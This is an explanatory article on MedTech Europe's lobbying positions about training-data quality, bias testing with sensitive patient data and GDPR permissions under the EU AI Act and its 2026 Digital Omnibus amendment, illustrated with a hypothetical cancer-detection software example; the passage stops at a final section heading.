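# MedTech Europe on data governance, bias and data protection under the EU AI Act

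## What rules govern the data behind medical AI, and where does MedTech Europe stand?

MedTech Europe is the trade association of the European medical technology industry, which makes medical devices, laboratory diagnostics and digital health products. Since 2020 it has argued with EU lawmakers about the scans, test results and patient records that developers use to build and test medical artificial intelligence. The argument centres on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Other EU laws also affect this data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) determine what evidence a manufacturer needs before it may sell a device.

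MedTech Europe's members include more than 140 multinational corporations and more than 45 medical technology associations. It says it represents some 38,000 businesses in a market worth roughly €170 billion in 2024. According to its industry figures, 90% of these businesses are small or medium-sized, and the sector employs more than 930,000 people (MedTech Europe, 2025).

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For medical AI, this is usually the device manufacturer, so MedTech Europe's members would have to gather the data, document them, check them for bias and pay for the work. They know better than most what clinical data look like in practice, and they also have a commercial reason to prefer lighter duties and later deadlines.

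A hypothetical manufacturer plans to sell software that detects cancer on scans, trained on images from several hospitals. Because the software is for diagnosis, it is itself a medical device under the MDR. (Software that analysed blood or tissue samples would come under the IVDR.) The AI Act classes such a product as high-risk, subject to its strictest product duties, if a product law listed in the Act's Annex I covers it and requires an independent body to assess it. The vast majority of AI-enabled devices meet both conditions, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, which includes diagnostic imaging software among its examples. The only possible exceptions are a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain devices in the lowest risk class. The scan software will have to comply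 with Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data and data governance.

### Training, validation and testing data

Article 10 applies to three kinds of data, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions.

Manufacturers use training data to fit the system's "learnable parameters", the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it processes scans. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the model or when training stops. They do this tuning partly to prevent overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training scans and then fails on new ones. They may keep a separate validation set or split one off from the training data. They use testing data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the product goes on sale.

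The independence matters because developers use the validation results to make choices. After fifty rounds of adjustment, a good score on the validation scans partly reflects adjustment to those particular scans. Scans that played no role in development give a fairer measure of performance.

"Validation" has different meanings in device law and the AI Act. In device law it means confirming that the finished product meets its intended purpose, which is much closer to what the AI Act calls testing. A manufacturer that says it "validated" its software on 5,000 scans could therefore mean either that it showed the finished software performs as intended or that it used the scans to tune the model.

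### What Article 10 requires

The AI Act's preamble sets out the purpose of the data duties in *Recital 67*, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. High-quality data should help a high-risk system perform safely and as intended, and keep it from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination.

Article 10(2) requires data governance and management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, lists eight matters that these practices must cover, each illustrated below using the scan software.

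- (a) Relevant design choices. The manufacturer decides, for instance, whether the software should look for tumours in one organ or several, and whether it should mark a spot on the image or score the whole scan. Each choice calls for different data.
- (b) Data collection and the origin of the data: which hospitals, which scanners, which years. For personal data the practices must also cover the original purpose of the collection. For a hospital scan that was normally the patient's own care.
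- (c) Preparation, which includes annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. Radiologists who outline tumours by hand will sometimes disagree, and the manufacturer needs a rule for settling such cases.
- (d) Assumptions about what the data measure and represent. If the label "cancer" rests on a radiologist's reading and no biopsy confirmed it, the model learns to predict the reading, mistakes included.
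- (e) An assessment of the availability, quantity and suitability of the data sets needed. Scans of common tumours may be plentiful while those of a rare type number a few dozen.
- (f) Examination for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provision singles out systems whose outputs influence later inputs. Suppose hospitals order follow-up scans only for patients whom the software flags, and the manufacturer retrains the model on those scans. The tumours that the software missed would then be absent from the new data, and the model could not learn from them.
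- (g) Appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found under point (f). The manufacturer might obtain more scans from a group on which the software performs badly. To find such a group it may first need sensitive information about patients, such as ethnic origin, for which a separate provision, Article 4a, sets conditions.
- (h) Data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and ways to address them. If the manufacturer has no scans of patients with metal implants, it could collect some, or it could exclude those patients from the software's intended purpose.

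Article 10(3) sets requirements for the data sets themselves. For the product's intended purpose, they must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system will be used. A manufacturer may meet these criteria with a combination of data sets, so a hospital with few elderly patients can still contribute data if another hospital's data makes up the difference. The Commission's first draft did not include the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", and MedTech Europe objected to their absence.

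Under Article 10(4), data sets must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. Software used in a national cancer screening programme will mostly process scans of healthy people, whereas many patients at a specialist clinic will have cancer, so results from one setting may not apply to the other. The same is true of a model trained on American scans and sold to hospitals in Portugal.

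Article 10 sets no minimum number of scans, no maximum rate of labelling errors and no list of groups that the data must represent. Manufacturers expect harmonised standards to supply these details. Such standards are technical specifications that give companies a recognised way to show that they comply, but they are late. Until they arrive, manufacturers have to judge whether their data are "sufficiently representative", and an assessor may disagree.

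### What the GDPR adds

Article 10 sets quality standards for data, but the manufacturer's permission to use a patient's scan has to come from the GDPR.

A scan that someone can trace back to a patient is personal data. Because it reveals something about the patient's health, it also belongs to the special categories that Article 9 GDPR protects. To use the scan, a manufacturer needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as the patient's consent or the company's own legitimate interests. It also needs an exception to Article 9's ban on using such data, such as explicit consent or scientific research on the basis of EU or national law. Even a company with a strong legitimate interest in training a cancer detector may not use identifiable scans if no Article 9 exception applies. The GDPR does not cover anonymous scans, but deleting the patients' names is often not enough to make a scan anonymous.

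The GDPR and the AI Act can be in tension. Under the GDPR, a company should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. Article 10 of the AI Act gives companies reasons to collect data from many hospitals and many kinds of patient, and to know enough about those patients to notice when the software works less well for some of them.

### How a device reaches the market

The MDR and IVDR also require clinical evidence, the data and evaluations a manufacturer uses to show that its device is safe and performs as intended. MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) outlines the usual route to market. The manufacturer first tests the device under real-world conditions, in a clinical investigation under the MDR or a performance study under the IVDR. For the scan software, that could mean comparing its findings with confirmed diagnoses. At this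 stage the device is not yet on the market and doesn't need a CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by public authorities, then assesses whether the device conforms to the rules. If it does, the manufacturer can affix the CE marking and sell the software throughout the EU.

The notified body is to check the AI Act's requirements within the device approval procedure, so the Act does not create a second approval. The manufacturer draws up a single set of technical documentation for both laws. According to Fimea, the Finnish Medicines Agency, the device regulations require clinical data that are reliable and represent the intended use, while the AI Act sets requirements for the quality, management and transparency of the training, validation and testing data. For the scan software, the clinical evidence shows how well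 the finished product works, while Article 10 covers the images the manufacturer used to build it.

### When the duties start

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package that also covers the GDPR and other data laws. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to the AI part on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new timetable, the high-risk duties, including Article 10, apply to AI in medical devices from 2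 August 2028.

MedTech Europe has given two different dates for the deadline that this replaced. In a June news item, MedTech Europe (2026) described a postponement from 2 August 2026, which would be a two-year delay. Three months earlier, MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) gave the existing date as 2 August 2027. The legal text confirms the March paper's date, so device manufacturers have gained one year. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page shows that the original Act applied in general from 2 August 2026, but that Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" applied only from 2 August 2027. Article 6(1) is the provision that makes AI in regulated products high-risk.

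The slip is understandable because the earlier date was correct for the other group of high-risk systems, those the Act lists by use in Annex III. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties, and mentions only later that the two groups had different dates.

The legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of standards and national authorities. MedTech Europe had used similar arguments to ask for a longer delay. In *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (August 2025), it requested a start date of 2 August 2029, and by March 2026 it wanted the duties to start two years after a formal declaration that standards, guidance and notified bodies were ready. The Commission had proposed a weaker version of that condition, in which the duties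 would start twelve months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and on 2 August 2028 at the latest. The final law drops the condition but keeps the 2 August 2028 date, so manufacturers can plan for a fixed day but have no guarantee that the standards will exist by then.

If the manufacturer lawfully places the scan software on the market before 2 August 2028, it can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. It could be hard to tell whether retraining the software on new scans counts as a significant change.

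### MedTech Europe's three lines of argument

MedTech Europe does not oppose regulation of medical AI. Its digital health director, Alexander Olbrechts (2026), wrote in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the question for policymakers "has never been whether to regulate it" but how to regulate it well. On data, the association first wants duties that manufacturers can meet with the clinical data that exist. In March 2024 it welcomed the final data rules as closer to the "technological realities of training and validation". It also wants the duties to fit the GDPR, so that safeguards for sensitive data build on those already in force instead of adding a stricter parallel set. Finally, it wants the AI requirements to reach manufacturers through the device regulations, the MDR and IVDR. The Omnibus did not make that change, and MedTech Europe has since raised it in the ongoing revision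 of the two regulations.

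## Why did MedTech Europe object to "error-free" and complete data?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. Clinical data rarely meet that standard, because patients move and blur the image, hospitals leave fields in their records empty, and radiologists disagree about what a scan shows. MedTech Europe objected that the requirement was unworkable and that manufacturers sometimes need flawed data to test a product properly. Its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* still describes "quality data" as a way to reduce malfunctions and unintended bias.

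### Four versions of Article 10(3)

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council and the European Parliament then each adopt a position, and the three institutions negotiate a final text. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) includes a September 2023 table that shows the three positions on Article 10(3) side by side. The last row below comes from the adopted text, issued by the Council of the European Union (2024).

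| Version | Representativeness | Errors | Completeness | Mentions the intended purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors" | "complete" | No |
| Council, December 2022 | "representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete "to the best extent possible" | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" | "as complete as possible" | Yes |
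| Final law, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete "to the best extent possible" | Yes |

Read literally, the Commission's version required data to be error-free, so a single wrong label among 50,000 scans would have put the manufacturer in breach, however carefully it had checked the data.

The Council's version required manufacturers to make their data as error-free and complete as possible. If a notified body found mislabelled scans, it would have to ask whether the manufacturer could have caught them. But the Council did not qualify "representative" in the same way, so the text made no similar allowance for a company with only a few dozen scans of a rare tumour.

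Parliament came closest to regulating the process. A manufacturer that had a second radiologist check every label could have complied even if both radiologists missed some mistakes. Parliament also added "sufficiently" and tied completeness to the intended purpose, so that a cancer detector would not need every field in a patient's file. Its text was more explicit than the others in applying the duty to labels as well as images. Parliament wanted the quality criteria to apply only as far as "technically feasible" for the market segment, but the negotiators dropped that limit.

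In the final law, "sufficiently" and the reference to the intended purpose come from Parliament, and "to the best extent possible" comes from the Council. The final wording on errors may be stricter than Parliament's proposal. A company that ran an appropriate check would have met Parliament's test, but under the final wording an assessor can still ask whether a better check was possible. Article 10(3) no longer mentions labels, but Recital 67 in the preamble still does.

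### The objections of December 2022

The Council adopted its position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022. MedTech Europe's four-page reaction, dated the next day, has one paragraph on data governance.

MedTech Europe said the list of governance practices in Article 10(2) made data collection look like part of training, validation and testing, when in practice collection comes before all three. It also wanted to add the words "if applicable" to the list, because some items apply only to some stages. In its view, design choices affect training and validation but not collection or testing, and data preparation affects only collection.

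These are the weaker complaints. Article 10(2) applies to data sets, and a rule about where a test set came from does not imply that anyone collects data during the test. The examples are doubtful too. If a manufacturer decides that its software should mark the exact position of a tumour, the test scans need labels showing that position, so the design choice affects testing. Someone also has to label and clean those scans, which is data preparation. The lawmakers did not add "if applicable", but they clarified in Article 10(1) that the quality criteria apply "whenever such data sets are used", which helps a manufacturer that has no separate validation set.

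MedTech Europe also called Article 10(3) inconsistent with Recital 44, without explaining how. Recitals help courts and authorities interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles. In the general approach of the Council of the European Union (2022), Recital 44 was considerably more lenient than the article, which qualified its requirement only with "to the best extent possible". Under the recital, data sets should be as complete and free of errors as possible "in view of the intended purpose", taking into account, "in a proportionate manner", technical feasibility, the state of the art, the availability of data, and risk management measures that deal with shortcomings in the data. A manufacturer with too few scans of a rare tumour could have relied on that passage and, for instance, warned hospitals that the software was less reliable for such tumours.

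This complaint was justified, but the outcome was mixed for manufacturers. Lawmakers added the reference to the intended purpose to the final article. But they deleted the language most useful to industry, the words about proportionality, feasibility and the availability of data, from the recital, now number 67. The recital now largely repeats the article, and the two texts agree partly because of that deletion.

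The remaining objection was about robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working in poor conditions. MedTech Europe wrote that providers have to use "suboptimal data or deliberately introduce errors" to test it.

### When a test needs flawed data

The AI Act itself requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (Article 15(4)). Article 15(5) also calls, where appropriate, for measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. A manufacturer can hardly show either kind of resilience using only perfect images.

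Suppose the manufacturer of the scan software tests it on 1,000 sharp images, 200 of them from patients with confirmed cancer. The software flags 184 of the 200, or 92%. The manufacturer then blurs the same images, much as a patient's movement would, and runs the test again. The software now flags 150, or 75%. Only the blur has changed, so the drop of 17 percentage points measures its effect. The manufacturer could then retrain the model with blurred examples or make the software reject images below a certain sharpness. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state known circumstances that may affect accuracy, so the manufacturer would have to tell hospitals about the problem.

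Wrong labels do a different kind of damage. Suppose 20 of the 800 patients labelled healthy also had cancer, but the radiologist missed it on their sharp scans. If the software misses the same 20, the test counts each miss as correct. The reported detection rate stays at 92%, while the true rate is 184 out of 220, or about 84%. The manufacturer can't see this weakness in the test results, because the errors are in the labels it uses to check the software.

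MedTech Europe's objection is therefore sound for realistic flaws in the input, but not for errors in the labels. A test set can contain blurred scans and still be accurate, as long as the diagnoses are right and the manufacturer records which images it altered. MedTech Europe does not make this distinction in its short paragraph, and neither did the Commission when it wrote "free of errors".

The objection probably overstated the practical danger. The Council's 2022 text also called for resilience to errors and faults, so the lawmakers can't have meant to forbid the tests that would demonstrate that resilience. The phrase "to the best extent possible" did not fully answer the objection, since every flaw would still be something to minimise. The reference to the intended purpose answers it better, because if hospitals will use the software on patients who cannot lie still, blurred scans belong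 in the test data.

### The joint statement of June 2023

MedTech Europe raised the issue again with a broader group. Their *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023) called a requirement for error-free and complete data "neither practicable nor desirable" if testing takes place under real-world conditions. The signatories also feared that the wording would hinder the use of real-world data, which in healthcare usually means information from routine care, such as patient records.

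ESR, the European Society of Radiology, was one of the eleven signatories and lists the others:

- two industry associations, MedTech Europe and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT
- bodies for health professionals and medical science: the European Association of Urology, the European Federation of Nurses Associations, the European Specialist Nurses Organisation and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine
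- the European Health Management Association
- two digital health networks, ECHAlliance and the Digital Health Society
- a patient organisation, Lung Cancer Europe.

The list shows that the concern extended beyond companies that stood to save on compliance costs. Radiologists know how often scans are imperfect. But the organisations signed a statement on four broad topics, only one of which was data, so their support is weak evidence that each had studied Article 10(3) closely. The statement contains no figures or case studies on the data requirement, only the observation that data sets are "often incomplete or inaccurate".

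The objection was also out of date. The Council had softened the wording six months earlier, and Parliament adopted its own softer version on 14 June 2023, the date of the statement. The signatories discussed Parliament's amendments in detail elsewhere, but they criticised the data quality requirement as if no one had changed it. Only the Commission's version still contained the absolute requirement. That version was still part of the negotiations, so there was some reason to keep objecting, but by then neither the Council nor Parliament, which had to agree on the law, was defending it.

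The worry about real-world data was a stronger objection to the Commission's text than to the later versions. Routine records always have gaps, and a literal demand for completeness could have excluded most of them. Under the later wording, "to the best extent possible", a gap that no one can fill is not a breach. Lawmakers had good reason to keep some completeness requirement, because gaps are often not random. If doctors record smoking history mainly for patients with a cough, a model trained on those records may learn more about doctors' recording habits than about smoking.

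MedTech Europe welcomed the final data rules in March 2024 but did not say which changes it had in mind. It mentioned training and validation but not testing, which was the subject of its robustness objection.

The record does not show that MedTech Europe's lobbying produced the change. The Council adopted "to the best extent possible" the day before the association's reaction and half a year before the joint statement, so the phrase cannot have come from either document. MedTech Europe had been lobbying before then, and those earlier contacts may have influenced the text. The Council's negotiating table records only which institution a text came from. It attributes the compromise on Article 10(3) to Parliament, even though one of the key phrases came from the Council.

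### What the standards still have to settle

The softer wording leaves manufacturers to make judgements that the Commission's absolute version did not allow. They must decide whether 40 scans of a rare tumour are "sufficiently representative", or whether people over 80 can make up 5% of the training data when they are 15% of the patients whom hospitals will scan. They must also decide how much checking satisfies "to the best extent possible". A third radiologist could read every scan, and biopsies could confirm more of the diagnoses, but the article does not specify when the cost of further checking becomes unreasonable.

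Harmonised standards are meant to help with such questions. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are writing them through a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Two of its drafts are most relevant here. The first, prEN 18284, covers data sets. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, four criteria that closely match the terms of Article 10(3).

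James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for this draft, outlined its June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version had separate chapters on raw data and annotations, so it treated the quality of a scan separately from the quality of its label. Another chapter covered the independence of testing data. Davenport also noted that legal phrases such as "strictly necessary" are difficult to turn into a technical standard. That phrase comes from the rules on sensitive data, but "sufficiently representative" poses much the same problem.

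The other draft, prEN 18283, covers the assessment and treatment of bias, whether it comes from the data or the algorithm's design. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the scope as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. Article 10 instead covers bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination. A manufacturer could therefore follow its own specification and still overlook a bias that the law covers, unless the finished standard closes that gap.

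Both documents are late, as is the rest of the programme. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the main AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. Since then, the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, has been published, but the risk management standard is still under development, according to a list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives a start date of September 2024 and a draft number for the data set standard, but no publication date.

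In March 2024, MedTech Europe's main request on standards was that new ones fit with those already in use. It asked CEN and CENELEC to consult the groups that write medical device standards, so that a general AI standard would not duplicate or contradict a device standard. Its example was risk management, for which device makers already follow their own standard. It also wanted applicable international standards to take precedence over European ones. That would save work for companies that sell worldwide, but an international standard may not cover everything Article 10 requires, such as the examination for biases that could lead to discrimination under EU law. MedTech Europe did not propose a measure of representativeness or an acceptable rate of labelling errors.

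## Can manufacturers lawfully use patient data to train medical AI and test it for bias?

Suppose the manufacturer of the cancer software tests it on 1,000 patients who have the disease. The software detects the cancer in 909 of them (90.9%). The manufacturer then splits the patients by ethnic origin. The software detects 874 of 950 cancers (92%) in the larger group, but only 35 of 50 (70%) in the smaller one. This gap barely shows in the overall rate because the smaller group makes up only 5% of the patients. The manufacturer could not have found the gap without a record of each patient's ethnic origin.

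The result for the smaller group is also very uncertain. With 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 57% to 83%. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since the larger group's range is about 90% to 94%. But the manufacturer can't tell whether its software misses one in six cancers in the smaller group or more than two in five. To cut the margin of error from 13 percentage points to 4, it would need about 500 patients from that group, which means collecting ten times as much sensitive data.

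Ethnic origin, like the scans themselves, is special category data under the GDPR. Age and sex are not, so comparing men and women requires no additional special category data. The AI Act permits manufacturers to use special category data to check for bias, under strict conditions. To train the software, they have to find a permission in the GDPR, which lawmakers are still negotiating over.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

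Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special category data where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The permission relies on the exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR, and the GDPR's other conditions still apply.

MedTech Europe (2021) supported this permission in its August 2021 response to the Commission's proposal, but complained that the Act lacked a sufficient legal ground for processing personal data in general. Its *Feedback to the European Commission on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned more strongly a month later that GDPR provisions might leave companies "unable to comply with the AI Act".

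The complaint identified a real gap, since Article 10 requires representative data without giving permission to use it. But "unable" is too strong as a general claim, because a company can comply with both laws by using anonymous scans or getting patients' explicit consent. These options may not provide enough data, or the right data. For example, patients who consent may differ from those who refuse, which would make the data less representative.

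In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader provision, Article 4a. It would have covered all AI systems and models, as well as the organisations that use them ("deployers"). It would also have lowered the threshold for high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle. The two bodies accepted that using sensitive data for bias checks creates risks for the people concerned, but noted that undetected bias could harm many more people once a system is on the market. They asked lawmakers to restore the strict necessity requirement and to limit the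 extension to sufficiently serious cases.

Lawmakers largely followed this advice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) applies the strict necessity requirement to everyone who relies on Article 4a. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the permission covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

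In medicine, the extension mainly helps hospitals, since manufacturers of high-risk devices already had permission. A hospital can now check whether the cancer software works equally well for its own patients, although Article 4a does not require this. Manufacturers can use the permission before their Article 10 duties begin in August 2028, because lawmakers wanted to give companies time to prepare, as they explained in recital 9.

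Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively for the bias check.
- (b) The company puts technical limits on re-use of the data and applies "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures". These include pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate.
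- (c) Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the company controls and documents that access.
- (d) The company does not transmit or transfer the data to "other parties" or let them access it.
- (e) The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) The company's records of processing explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

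### Do the safeguards go too far?

In its March 2026 consultation response, MedTech Europe strongly supported Article 4a but argued that several safeguards went beyond the GDPR. It objected to points (b), (d) and (f), but Article 10(5) already contained the same conditions, as recital 9 of the amending regulation confirms. All three points remain in the adopted text.

The general argument also has a legal weakness. Article 9(2)(g) GDPR requires any law that relies on the public interest exception to include "suitable and specific measures" to protect people's rights. Lawmakers therefore had to write some safeguards into the AI Act rather than refer companies to the GDPR's general rules, although they could have worded those safeguards differently.

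On security, MedTech Europe argued that the GDPR lets companies choose measures to suit the context and risks of the processing, whereas point (b) sets a "blanket" state-of-the-art standard. But Article 32 GDPR also requires companies to take the state of the art into account, alongside other factors including cost, which point (b) does not mention. A small manufacturer might therefore find it harder under Article 4a to reject a technique as too expensive. For records that combine diagnoses with ethnic origin, the risk is so high that both rules should usually lead to similar protection.

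MedTech Europe has a better case on access. It described point (d) as a ban on access by "third parties" and asked that companies be allowed to use processors, such as cloud providers, which handle data on another company's behalf. The GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors, so a ban on third parties would not affect them. But the adopted text bars "other parties", which the GDPR does not define and which, taken literally, could include cloud providers. The actual wording therefore supports the objection better than MedTech Europe's paraphrase does.

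Two provisions support a narrower reading of the ban. Point (c) allows access for authorised persons and does not require them to be the company's own employees. The AI Act's assessment rules also give notified bodies access to data sets where necessary, and a literal ban could block that access. But lawmakers did not clarify how to read the ban, and a manufacturer that keeps all its data in the cloud needs to know before it starts. A cautious manufacturer could run the software inside the hospital and take away only the detection rate for each group. The hospital would then need its own permission for the check.

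MedTech Europe objects to point (f) because it adds legal reasoning to the record of processing activities that Article 30 GDPR requires companies to keep. MedTech Europe describes this record as a factual inventory of who uses which data, for what purpose and with what safeguards. It argues that the added reasoning duplicates the data protection impact assessment, a separate document in which companies analyse the necessity and risks of processing.

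This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the extra work looks small. A manufacturer already has to establish under point (a) that other data would not work, so it could use the same text in both documents. Lawmakers could have allowed a cross-reference, as they did elsewhere in the regulation for deployers that have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

The deletion rule in point (e) could cause manufacturers more trouble, although it is not among MedTech Europe's examples. If the manufacturer corrects the gap in the cancer software and deletes the data on patients' ethnicity, it cannot repeat the same test after the next update. It would have to collect the data again, or justify keeping it because the correction was not yet complete.

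Digital rights groups think the safeguards are too weak. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, warned that Article 4a could make the use of sensitive data in AI development normal instead of exceptional. They argued that pseudonymisation is not enough because advanced AI tools can identify people in supposedly protected data sets. They also pointed out that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the AI Act's other duties, which makes misuse harder for regulators to detect.

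That last concern applies less to medical AI, since most AI devices are high-risk. The concern about identification is more serious. In a group of 50 patients with the same cancer, age, hospital and ethnic origin together may identify one person even without a name. But pseudonymisation is only one of the required safeguards, and the limits on access and the duty to delete the data matter more for a group this small.

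### What permission covers training?

Correcting a bias may involve retraining the cancer detector, for example with more scans from the smaller group. Article 4a permits this only as far as it is strictly necessary for the correction. It does not cover building the product in the first place, for which the manufacturer has to satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9 GDPR for every identifiable scan.

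Getting patients' consent is often impractical for scans that hospitals took years ago. MedTech Europe therefore asked in March 2026 for changes to several other legal routes to using patient data. Some of these already exist, and the Commission had proposed the others in the GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus.

Two existing GDPR exceptions are particularly relevant. Article 9(2)(i) covers public interest in public health, including the quality and safety of medical devices, and Article 9(2)(j) covers scientific research. Both require a basis in EU or national law. MedTech Europe says companies often can't find a law that explicitly covers what they want to do, because the safeguards are in non-binding guidance. It wants both exceptions to refer only to the safeguards in Article 89 GDPR.

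The request makes more sense for research than for public health, since Article 89 deals with archiving, research and statistics. Lawmakers currently decide which uses of health data to allow under these exceptions, and MedTech Europe's proposal would remove that democratic check by leaving more of the judgement to companies. The change also would not fully harmonise the rules, because Article 9(4) GDPR lets member states set further conditions for health and genetic data.

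The research route also depends on what counts as research. The Commission proposed a definition in Article 4(38) GDPR that included innovation and technological development and allowed a commercial aim. MedTech Europe supported this definition and wanted product development and performance studies to qualify if they benefit society.

The data protection authorities backed the idea of a single definition, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, but were more cautious about industry. Kaufmann (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*, reads their February opinion as meaning that product research and development is not necessarily scientific research. For the cancer software, a study of whether AI can detect a certain tumour at all might qualify, while routine retraining to improve an existing product might not. The EDPB has since adopted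 guidelines on using personal data in scientific research, according to the Icelandic government portal Island.is (*Guidelines on data processing for scientific research*, 2026).

The Commission also proposed a new exception for AI, Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in Article 9(5). Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they found, unless removal required disproportionate effort. The exception does not suit a manufacturer that collects cancer scans on purpose, though it might suit a company that trains a chatbot on web pages and picks up some health information by accident.

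MedTech Europe welcomed the new exception but objected that its conditions could hinder both intentional and unintentional uses of sensitive data, even when the data is needed to make AI accurate and representative. This objection is strong for medical AI. However, MedTech Europe's proposed remedy, to keep the measures proportionate and in line with existing GDPR safeguards, would not be limited to medical AI. A general AI exception that allowed intentional use would let any company, including an advertiser, seek to use health data for any AI product. An exception limited to regulated medical devices would address the industry's concern with less risk, but MedTech Europe did not propose one.

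The last proposal, Article 88c, would have confirmed that companies may rely on their legitimate interests as the Article 6 legal basis for developing and operating AI. MedTech Europe supported it, but wanted lawmakers to remove an exception for national laws and to avoid listing specific protective measures. Even if lawmakers adopted Article 88c with these changes, the manufacturer would still need an Article 9 exception for its scans.

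The authorities did not oppose Article 88c in principle but thought it would add little clarity, according to Techzine's *European regulators criticize weakening GDPR*. A company would still have to apply a three-step test of identifying a legitimate interest, showing that the processing was necessary and checking that patients' interests did not outweigh its own.

### When do coded scans count as personal data?

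A manufacturer could avoid these questions if the GDPR did not apply to its data. If a hospital replaces each patient's name with a code, keeps the key and sends the scans to the manufacturer, the hospital can still identify the patients. Whether the manufacturer holds personal data depends on how the law defines identifiability.

MedTech Europe favours judging whether data are personal by the means a particular company is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, which it calls the "whose hands" approach. If the manufacturer has no realistic way to identify anyone from the scans, they would not be personal data in its hands. The Commission proposed writing this approach into Article 4(1) GDPR and cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*. It also proposed a new Article 41a, which would give it the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.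 MedTech Europe wanted the Commission to use that power only for high-level guidance.

Supporters see the change as codifying existing case law. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the pro-market policy blog Truth on the Market, makes this argument and also supports Article 41a. But in a February press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) "strongly" urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they said did not match the Court's judgments and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide what is no longer personal data, because this would determine where the GDPR applies.

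The change would help manufacturers less than it seems. The scans would still be personal data for the hospital, which would need a lawful ground to share them even if they were not personal data for the manufacturer. Bias testing also makes it harder to claim that the scans are anonymous, because comparing groups requires information such as each patient's age and ethnic origin, and every additional detail makes the patient easier to identify.

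### Where the GDPR proposal stands

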